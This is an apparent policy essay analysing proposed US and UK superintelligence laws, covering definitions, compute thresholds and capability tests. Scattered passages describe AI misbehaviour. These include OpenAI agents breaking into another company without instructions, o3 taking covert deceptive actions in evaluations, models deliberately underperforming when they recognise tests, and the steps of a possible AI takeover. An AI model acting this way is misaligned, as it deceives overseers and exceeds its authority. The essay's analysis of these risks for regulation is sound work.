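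Under Hawley's bill, a developer that joins the program and supplies what the department requests could release its model even if the model performs alarmingly in the tests. The bill also defines deployment as giving people access outside the developer's custody, so the ban on deployment would not stop a company from using such a model in its own research.

The results would inform later decisions. The department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days and advise Congress on whether controlled systems could reach superintelligence. The government's options would include nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This approach suits a legislator who thinks Congress knows too little to ban anything yet, provided superintelligence does not arrive before the recommendations.

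Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee included a similar testing program in a draft. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, objected that the program's costs would put American products behind those of other nations and hurt startups most. Few startups can afford to train frontier models, however, which weakens the point about startups.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only in narrow circumstances. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent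 evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the labs periodically. The labs could pay their own evaluators if the fee did not depend on the findings. Evaluators would have to report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A federal judge would then decide whether to halt the model, according to the newsletter BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

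Anthropic told Politico that these were "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June. Many safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. That could happen if the new procedure replaced the improvised powers that Commerce used against Anthropic's own models. The draft's rules on evaluators are also looser than those in another House proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. That proposal would require large developers to hire licensed auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reported in June. Anthropic soon promised to rewrite part of its draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after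 a safety backlash*. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft.

A judge can protect a company from an agency that panics or bears a grudge, and a $1 billion threshold is at least specific. But the word "imminent" is a problem, because evaluators might be confident that a model was making a catastrophe more likely within a few years and still have nothing a judge could act on.

### Halting construction or research

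Before turning to superintelligence, Sanders tried to halt data center construction. In March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which went to the same committee as Hawley's bill. Companies would have to stop building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. One condition is that the government review AI products before release. Others concern jobs, electricity bills, the climate, subsidies and union labor. Even proof that superintelligence was safe would therefore not be enough to restart construction, and a legislator concerned only about superintelligence would also have to vote for the unrelated conditions.

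The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power, which every large training run needs, but companies could still train better models in existing data centers. Sanders's bill would also forbid exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, which partly addresses concerns about China. Taken literally, this provision would cut off many allies too.

The British bill is also a ban, and in some ways harsher than the American one. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 under a procedure that lets an ordinary MP make a short case for a new law. The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, may differ from the text Parliament considers. Under the draft, anyone who tried to develop superintelligence, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover,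 whichever is greater. Intending the work to be beneficial would not be a defense.

ControlAI's draft would also restrict steps toward superintelligence. Developers would have to take precautions against improving certain dangerous skills, such as hacking and manipulating people. Letting AI systems do much of AI research without human approval at each stage would be a crime with the same maximum penalties as building a superintelligence. The home secretary could send inspectors into labs and suspend work there. In an emergency, the secretary could order a company to stop for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule.

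The bill's prospects are poor. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the second reading, normally the first full debate, for 13 November. Pinsent Masons noted that bills of this type very rarely become law. Sobel seems to know this, and wrote that the bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". It may already have had a small effect, since the government was exploring narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

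### How each measure would treat one model

Suppose an American company trains a new model in a data center it already owns in California. The model is large enough that all these laws cover it. In tests, it does most of the company's AI research without help, finds security holes the staff missed, and twice misleads its testers. The company plans to use the model to design its successor and to sell access to it in six months. Nobody can name a particular disaster it is about to cause.

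| Measure | What it would stop | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Running the model without a working off-switch | Training, sale and work on the successor, unless the government orders a slowdown or shutdown |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Some unauthorized agents in the networks of federal agencies and contractors | Everything the company does in its own lab |
| S. 2938 (testing) | Selling the model without joining the testing program | Selling it after bad results, and using it to design the successor |
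| S. 4214 (data centers) | Building or upgrading a data center for the successor | This model, and any successor that existing data centers can train |
| Anthropic's draft | Nothing yet, because no judge could find an imminent risk | Training, sale and work on the successor |
| UK bill, in ControlAI's draft | Letting the model run AI research by itself in Britain | The same work in California |

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would have stopped this company before it trained the model. None of the American alternatives would have done that, and none would clearly prevent the model from designing a successor that its makers understood even less.

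The weaker measures look better if the example changes slightly. If evaluators found that the model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon next month, a judge could block the model under Anthropic's draft. If the model broke into another company during a test, as OpenAI's agents did, a kill switch would help if someone noticed in time. These laws suit dangers that people can see coming, or can survive once and learn from. A legislator who expects AI to go wrong gradually, with many failures like the July breach before anything irreversible, can reasonably start with them. The case for a ban is strongest if the step to superintelligence might happen quickly inside a lab, without a clear warning.

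Nobody knows which of these is more likely, and a legislator does not have to plan for only one, since an off-switch and mandatory testing would also be useful under a ban. Testing might even be necessary for one. The imagined model is better than people at AI research, but the tests did not show that it is better at nearly everything, so a ban on superintelligence without a pause might not cover it. Someone would have to decide whether it or its successor qualified as superintelligence, and tests like those in Hawley's bill could provide some of the evidence.

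## Defining superintelligence in law

An engineer who could go to prison for building a superintelligence needs to know beforehand which systems count as one. Most crimes don't raise this difficulty. A burglar, for example, knows before breaking in that the house belongs to someone else. A company starting a large training run knows how much computing power and data it will use, but it can only estimate what the model will be able to do, and has to test it after training to check. If the crime is building a system with certain abilities, the company may learn from those tests that it has already committed it.

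Hardly anyone seems to have worked on a legal definition of superintelligence until recently. For the 2024 post *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a blogger asked five to ten people that question. Some knew about policy, but none had thought about it. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the British government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that superintelligence was still "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition".

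*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions for 69 terms. People write definitions to build AI, study its effects or regulate it, and a definition that serves the first two purposes can fail at the third. The review also warns of "governance misspecification", which happens when legislators write a law around a stand-in for what they care about and the stand-in stops matching it. In the 1990s, for example, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with a threshold of 195 million operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade. "Superintelligence", by contrast, describes what legislators fear quite directly, but nobody can tell whether a machine qualifies by inspecting it.

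### Comparisons with people

According to research that the same review cites, policymakers tend to define AI by comparing it with people, while AI researchers more often describe a system's technical functions. Most definitions of superintelligence also compare it with people.

The usual meaning of the word comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which tentatively defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Greatly" rules out a system that is only slightly better than people, and "virtually all" rules out a chess program. The definition is precise enough for a book about what such a mind might do, but in a criminal trial, lawyers would argue about how much is "greatly" and which domains are "of interest", and to whom. They would also argue about which humans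 Bostrom meant, because a machine can beat the average adult at mathematics long before it beats the best mathematicians.

The Statement on Superintelligence is clearer about which humans the AI must outperform. Its preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so the AI would have to beat even the best person at nearly every cognitive task. The launch announcement used the looser "most" in place of "essentially all". In a statute, that difference might decide whether a particular model was legal.

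Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the House of Lords, preferred a definition from Google DeepMind, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). The DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI* (2023) by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, sorts AI into five levels. A system at Level 1 is about as capable as an unskilled person. A Level 2 system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, a Level 3 system reaches the 90th percentile, and a Level 4 system the 99th. A Level 5 system outperforms everyone. The paper rates narrow systems separately from general ones, so a chess program can reach Level 5 without being a superintelligence. Percentiles are an improvement on "greatly" because they are numerical.

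Hawley's testing bill, S. 2938, has a more detailed definition. Hawley introduced it in the U.S. Senate with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Under the bill, an AI is a superintelligence if it has, or someone can easily modify it to have, all of these characteristics:

- It can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
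- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making and learning.
- It can "potentially" alter or improve itself in a manner that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

The comparison with human performance alone would describe AGI. The requirements about autonomy and self-modification narrow the definition to systems that also act alone and might escape control. "Potentially" and "plausibly" are vague, but this matters little because S. 2938 would not make building a superintelligence an offense.

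### Two versions of the Sanders–Casar wording

Sanders and Casar seem to have borrowed Hawley's wording for a much harsher proposal. The summary they issued with their announcement on 3 September covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any that someone could easily modify to do so. Nearly all of the summary's wording on these points appears word for word in Hawley's bill, S. 2938. The overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, though both sets of drafters could have copied an earlier text.

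The changes in the Sanders–Casar summary all widen Hawley's definition. "Most domains" became "a broad range", which could be well under half. Hawley requires all three characteristics, while the summary requires only the comparison with people or an ability to disempower humanity. Every system that meets Hawley's definition would therefore also meet the summary's, as would many that cannot work alone for long or modify themselves.

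The word "match" is just as important, because a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what most people mean by AGI. A law with this wording would therefore ban AGI under the name of superintelligence. Sanders's office instead described a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence" in a statement the same day, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

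The full text of 23 September apparently sets a higher bar. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, described a system that beats human cognitive performance "in most domains or tasks". Cappelletti wrote that it "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call that it "exceeds human cognition across domains". These are paraphrases, but Stan's "most domains or tasks" is exactly Hawley's phrase, and a reporter is unlikely to have arrived at it independently. The sponsors therefore probably went back from "a broad range" to "most". It is less certain that they dropped "match", because a reporter might shorten "match or exceed" to "exceed". Sanders's own office had apparently done something similar on 3 September.

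A serious argument for keeping "match" is that a system as good as the best human AI researchers could run as thousands of copies and might design a much better successor within months. A line at "exceed" would then leave little time between the last legal system and the first illegal one. But a legislator who agrees to ban superintelligence has not agreed to ban AGI, which companies are openly trying to build and which OpenAI's president thinks the company may already have built. If the sponsors want to ban both, the bill would be easier to defend with both terms in its title.

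### The "easily modified" clause

Hawley's definition and the September summary also cover systems that someone could easily turn into a superintelligence. Without such a clause, a company could legally build a system that was one step short of superintelligence, and a customer or a thief could then complete it. Trained models are quite easy to change in ways that can make them noticeably more capable. Engineers can *fine-tune* a model, which means training it a little further on new data, for a small fraction of the original cost. They can also connect it to other software, give it a place to store notes or let it spend longer on each answer.

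If a law covers AI systems that can be "easily" modified, courts will have to decide what "easily" means. Gun law has raised a similar question. A reader's reply to *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, a lawyer's blog post, quotes the former federal ban on assault weapons, which covered magazines that could be "readily restored or converted" to hold more than 10 rounds. Courts have interpreted such phrases case by case. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that a machine gun could be "readily restored" to working order even though the job would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. A court could likewise ask how many hours, dollars and experts modifying an AI system would take.

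It is harder to check whether a model can be easily converted than whether a magazine can. A gunsmith can inspect a magazine, work out what the conversion would produce and try it safely, but nobody can yet inspect a model and reliably predict what it will do after more training. The surest way to find out is to make the change and test the result, which would create a superintelligence if the model can become one. A workable clause would need to specify how much effort still counts as easy, and probably also let approved testers make only part of the modification and estimate the effect of the rest.

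The accounts by Stan, Cappelletti and Roll Call do not mention the clause in the 23 September text, possibly just because it was too technical for a news story.

### The power to disempower humanity

A system can also count as a superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar bill without being better than people at most things. The summary covers AI with "sufficient capabilities" to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". By 23 September, the sponsors had added humanity's "destruction" to this second test, Cappelletti reported. The test would presumably cover a system that was very good at hacking and designing viruses but poor at law or literature.

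The word "undermining" is worryingly broad. A chatbot that spreads false rumors about an election arguably undermines the government, and chatbots can already do that. On a fair reading, such a chatbot would not meet the definition, because undermining the government counts only if it is a means of disempowering humanity, but a careful drafter would still leave the word out.

The lawyer's post, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, raises a deeper objection to such definitions. If a ban covers whatever could lead to human extinction, and only extinction proves that a system is covered, the rule "cannot trigger until after the damage is done". The Sanders–Casar wording partly avoids this problem because it concerns what a system can do, so a prosecutor could act before a coup, although only the coup itself would conclusively prove that the system was capable of it.

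Short of that, evaluators could divide a takeover into steps. The system would have to break into well-defended networks, obtain money, deceive or persuade people, probably acquire weapons, and keep a plan going for months while people tried to stop it. Evaluators could test each ability on computers cut off from the internet. If a model cannot complete one of the necessary steps even with generous help, it cannot complete a takeover, and its developer has good evidence that the model is legal.

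This works well for weak models and badly for strong ones. Once a model can do every step separately, evaluators no longer have a clear answer, because a series of simulated break-ins is very different from a real campaign against a government that fights back. A model that recognized the test might also deliberately do worse.

"Sufficient" is also hard to apply because whether a model meets the test depends on the world as well as on the model. A system that could cripple the banks this year might be unable to do so next year, after they have repaired their software. Ten thousand copies working together might cause harm that one copy could not, and the OpenAI breach in July involved more than a thousand agents. A model could therefore become illegal without anyone changing it, and its developer could do little to prevent that.

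ControlAI's draft for the British bill defines superintelligence only by the danger it poses. Under the draft, a superintelligence is a system that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, meaning the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. The bill Sobel introduced in September uses almost the same words, according to Pinsent Masons.

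Leaving out the comparison with people makes the definition easier to test. Security services already judge whether a hostile state or a terrorist group could do such damage, and they could run exercises in which a model attacks and real defenders respond. The weak point is the word "circumvent", because circumventing is much easier than neutralising. A drug dealer with an encrypted phone circumvents the police. The requirement of serious damage to national security excludes the phone, but might not exclude a very good hacking model.

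The draft also makes it less important to know exactly when a system becomes a superintelligence. A developer commits an offense by running a substantial risk of building one when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped. The court must consider whether the developer ignored warnings or test results. Similarly, a driver can break dangerous-driving laws without knowing the precise speed at which the car would leave the road. This solves part of the timing problem, but a judge would still need to know what counts as a superintelligence.

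The lawyer prefers crisp thresholds, such as the quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium used in nuclear agreements. Some readers were doubtful. One argued that the assault-weapons ban listed many specific features, many of them cosmetic, but left more powerful hunting rifles legal. Another wanted to start with a deliberately overbroad definition and narrow it as scientists learn more. That may be the best approach if the danger is close, but people could go to prison for breaking a rule that its drafters believed was too broad.

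### Measuring general ability

Any definition that compares AI with people needs a way to measure general ability. The most ambitious attempt comes from Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they imagine placing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, each of which pays out rewards. The agent's intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

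where π is the agent, μ is an environment and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The formula makes no reference to people and needs no list of human subjects. Unfortunately, no program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out the exact score of anything, including a person. It is a good definition for theory and useless to a prosecutor.

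*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes a more practical approach. It uses the psychology of human intelligence to divide ability into ten areas, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and vision, each worth 10 percent. A score of 100 percent means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored a little under 60 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

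Those scores are out of date, but their unevenness explains why "most domains" is hard to apply. Suppose a model beats people in five of ten areas, one of which is mathematics. It would be legal, because five is not most of ten. If mathematics were instead counted as algebra, geometry and statistics, and the model had mastered all three, the same model would beat people in seven of twelve areas and be illegal. The DeepMind paper does not solve this problem, since Morris and colleagues thought that nobody could list every task a general system might do and suggested a benchmark that people keep adding to. A law should probably name an official list of areas, though an agency would then have to defend each entry.

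Scores also depend on how people run the test. The same model can do much better with good software around it and more time to work on each question. If the questions were in its training data, a high score may reflect little more than memorization. Once a model answers every question correctly, the test can't show whether it is slightly or greatly better than humans. The human scores used for comparison also depend on who takes the test, how long they have, and what tools they can use.

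AI companies now mostly want high benchmark scores because they attract customers. Under a ban, they would want their models to score just below the legal limit, and could train a model to fail the official test while keeping most of its ability. The government would therefore have to run its own tests, with full access to the model and questions the companies had never seen.

### What each definition would do with Astra

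OpenAI's Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, is a useful test case. If it is AGI, as Greg Brockman suggested in a remark Axios reported, then it roughly equals skilled people across most cognitive tasks but does not greatly exceed them overall.

| Definition | What it requires | Would it catch Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains | No |
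| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Matches humans in most domains, works alone for long stretches and might modify itself to escape control | Arguably |
| UK bill, 2026 | Can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the authorities | Probably not |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches humans across a broad range of domains, or can disempower humanity | Yes |
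| Sanders–Casar text of 23 September 2026, as reported | Exceeds humans in most domains, or can destroy or disempower humanity | Probably not, unless "human" means an average adult |

Astra would meet the comparison with people in S. 2938's definition and might meet the rest. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company without instructions in July, so a newer model can presumably work alone. It is harder to say whether Astra could modify itself to escape control, but the bill requires only that it "potentially" could, in ways that "plausibly" would. A prosecutor would have a decent argument that Astra qualifies, although there is nothing to prosecute.

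The 3 September summary covers Astra even if Brockman exaggerated somewhat, because a model can fall short of AGI and still match people across a broad range of tasks. Whether the later text covers Astra depends on which people the drafters had in mind. Astra probably outperforms an average adult at most of what people do at a keyboard, but it probably does not outperform the best specialist in each field. Adding a phrase such as "the best human experts" would settle more cases than any argument about the meaning of "exceed".

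Nobody has shown that Astra could disempower humanity. People are still in charge three months after its release, but this is weak evidence that it can't, because a system might have the ability and no reason to use it. The July breach is slightly better evidence, at least about the earlier agents, because people managed to stop them. Astra very likely fails this test, but no score could establish that beyond doubt.

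### Whether the bill bans AI already in use

Critics soon argued that another part of the bill would outlaw present AI. Del Schlangen made this argument in Reason, a libertarian magazine, on 19 November 2026. Besides superintelligence, the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six precursor characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. When they announced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the listed traits. Schlangen concluded that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier labs develop now.

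METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also found supporting evidence. It estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People can argue about whether doubling the pace is "greatly" accelerating it but, as Schlangen observed, "automate" has no such qualifier, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

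A defender of the bill could reply that a press release is not a legal finding. Automating "the process" of AI research could mean doing the whole job, from choosing the question to training the next model, with little human involvement. A model that writes code and runs experiments under a scientist's direction automates only parts of it. Under this reading, the definition would exclude many current models, but the wording does not clearly require that reading, and a company would depend on a judge agreeing with it.

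The better answer concedes most of the charge. The bill would pause advanced AI development anyway, so its sponsors never promised to leave the frontier labs alone. Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems is consistent with stopping the most capable ones. The precursor ban also addresses the problem that makes a ban on superintelligence so hard to write, because a company can test whether a model can automate research while it is still far from able to overthrow anyone. A ban that applied only to superintelligence itself might take effect too late.

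The sponsors also seem to have expected companies to repair such models. According to their summary, the new agency would supervise the "destruction" of any superintelligence but only the "removal" of dangerous capabilities from other frontier systems. That distinction is sensible, and the bill would be much fairer if the ban on possession gave companies time to make the repairs before anyone faced prison. Removal would work better for some abilities than for others. Engineers might train a model not to resist a shutdown command, but its ability to automate AI research is largely its ability to write good software, which most of its customers are paying for.

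## Setting a trigger that can be measured

A company can't test a model for superintelligence before the model exists, so a law that relied only on such tests would let every training run start. Drafters therefore add a proxy that inspectors can check before or during training and that usually accompanies the abilities they fear. The Sanders–Casar bill uses two kinds of proxy. It pauses systems that took 10²⁵ or more operations to train (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), as Stan reported, and bans systems with precursor characteristics, such as the capacity to deceive humans. A company can calculate the number of operations before training starts. The characteristics are more closely related to the danger but much harder to measure.

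### Counting operations

Training compute appeals to legislators because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and because nobody performs 10²⁵ operations by accident. For language models, engineers estimate the total with a simple rule:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

C is the number of operations and N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes in training. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

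Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens of text. Then C is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8.3 × 10¹²), or about 10²⁵, which puts the model at the threshold. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can in theory do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data and might average 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, 10,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to train the model.

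That comes to roughly 7 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run costs $14 million to $21 million, not counting salaries or failed experiments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a figure of the same order for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which he said cost "a few $10M’s to train". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that training the model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

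Ten thousand chips is no longer a remarkable number. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A single training run using all of them at the same efficiency would reach 10²⁵ operations in about three and a half hours.

The line is also low compared with models people already use. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would begin at about half that model's compute. The pause letter of that month would have allowed models up to GPT-4's level. Epoch's latest full count of models above the line, from mid-2025, lists 33, plus another 22 that might qualify. The 33 include models from the big American labs, several Chinese developers, Mistral in France and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The number must be higher now,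 and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the British research organization GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

Outsiders can't make these counts precise, because developers often keep their figures secret. When they do, Epoch infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was more than four times too high. Errors of that size are tolerable in a chart of industry trends, but the government would need the developers' own records to prosecute.

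### The same number in other laws

Several laws already use training compute as a trigger, though none of them stops anyone from training a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes much lower limits for a treaty. The paper is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt.

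| Law or proposal | Training operations | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public reports on new models and reports of serious incidents, plus a published safety plan from the largest companies |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | A safety plan and incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
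| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ | A pause on development |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | 10²² and 10²⁴ | Monitoring above the lower figure, prohibition above the higher |

The EU and the Sanders–Casar bill use the same threshold, but the consequences of wrongly including a harmless model are far more serious under the bill. Its developer would lose the model under the bill's pause, but would only have to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork in the EU. The EU also lets developers argue that a model is less risky than its size suggests, and lets the Commission add smaller models that are as risky as those above the threshold. Published accounts of the Sanders–Casar pause mention neither kind of exception.

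The treaty proposal combines harsher consequences with a lower threshold, which would catch more harmless models. The 10,000 chips in the example would complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. The low threshold makes sense for people who think that one superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone, because they will accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss. It also gives the treaty a chance of lasting for decades, during which the same number of operations will produce increasingly capable models.

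### Why the threshold goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. The first known model above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though its scenarios for 2030 ranged from 61 to 528. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to deal with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

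Raising the threshold would reduce the workload but make the law less safe, because better algorithms are reducing the compute a model needs. In 2024 researchers at Epoch estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language ability had been halving about every eight months. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, and the 10,000 chips will train it in a day. To keep covering the same abilities, a regulator would have to cut the threshold to about a third of its level every year. Both changes are reasonable, but Congress would have to decide whether it wanted to single out the leading companies, which favors raising the threshold, or limit what models can do, which favors lowering it.

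The price of using AI has dropped even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

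This finding does not justify dividing 10²⁵ by 13 each year, because Roodman and Bye measured what it costs to run a model, and training costs need not fall at the same rate. Under the 6ND rule, a company that halves the number of parameters and doubles the number of tokens uses the same amount of compute for training, but gets a model that costs about half as much to run. Companies may also be selling below cost. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one set of annual declines between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, and another study that found declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on a harder one. Still, Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI was falling about six times faster than the price of computing power. Much of the difference presumably comes from smaller models that do the work of larger ones, and those are the models most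 likely to fall below a compute threshold.

This already happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the amount that would trigger the pause. DeepSeek then improved V3 through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. The company estimates that this last stage cost $294,000.

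Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to count. A model may write thousands of solutions to a problem before engineers adjust it, and a company could argue that writing them was not training. California's law partly addresses this by adding later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to the original total. A federal pause should do the same and specify whether discarded solutions count. Otherwise, a company could stop its first run just below 10²⁵ and continue with work it does not classify as training.

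*Distillation* is another way to get an able model cheaply. Engineers train a small model on the answers of a large one, so it picks up much of the large one's skill without repeating its training. The law has to specify whether the large model's compute counts toward the small one's total. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering distilled copies of frontier models if the copies cost more than $5 million to make, but many useful copies would cost less. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best openly available models that could run on a consumer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A pause would presumably slow the progress of these small models too, since there would be no new large models to learn from, but companies could go on distilling the existing ones.

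A training threshold also does not count the computation used to run a model, whether to work longer on each problem or to run more copies. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A limit on training would not have required OpenAI to run fewer agents in the test that led to the July breach.

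### Help with weapons

The precursor characteristics are meant to identify dangerous models of any size. Roll Call listed three of them: the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Under the 3 September summary, the new agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their life cycle, which would require tests that work on both unfinished and finished models.

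Uplift means help beyond what a person could get without the model. Evaluators usually begin with written exams. The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, covers practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to find online. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 percent of its questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent in their own specialties. A controlled trial measures uplift more directly by letting some participants use the model while others have only the internet. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a task about planning to acquire biological weapons. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who did not. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training, so it released the model under stricter safeguards.

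Neither method shows that anyone could make a weapon. Growing a virus takes equipment, materials and skill, so a novice with an excellent plan may still fail in the lab. A high exam score can also reflect good general knowledge of biology, which a vaccine researcher would want the model to have, so an agency that treated every high score as uplift would ban useful models.

When a test misses a dangerous capability, the cause is often how the company ran it. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to provide detailed information about them, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. Evaluators therefore need a version of the model without its safeguards. To test for nuclear weapons capabilities, they also need the government's help, because the information required for a good test is secret.

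The choice of baseline could also cause a test to miss dangerous models, though less obviously. Uplift compares a new model with what people already have, which now includes last year's models. Each release might pass because it adds only a little to its predecessor, even if a terrorist in 2027 had far more help than one in 2023. A law should use a fixed baseline, such as a person with a search engine and no AI.

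### Deceiving humans

Evaluators test for deception by giving a model a reason to deceive and watching what it does. They might tell it that poor results will lead to its replacement, let it find a way to falsify the results, and then ask what it did. OpenAI and the British evaluation group Apollo Research reported in 2025 that the model o3 took covert actions in 13 percent of such tests. Special training reduced this to 0.4 percent. But the training also made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested, which may explain some of the improvement.

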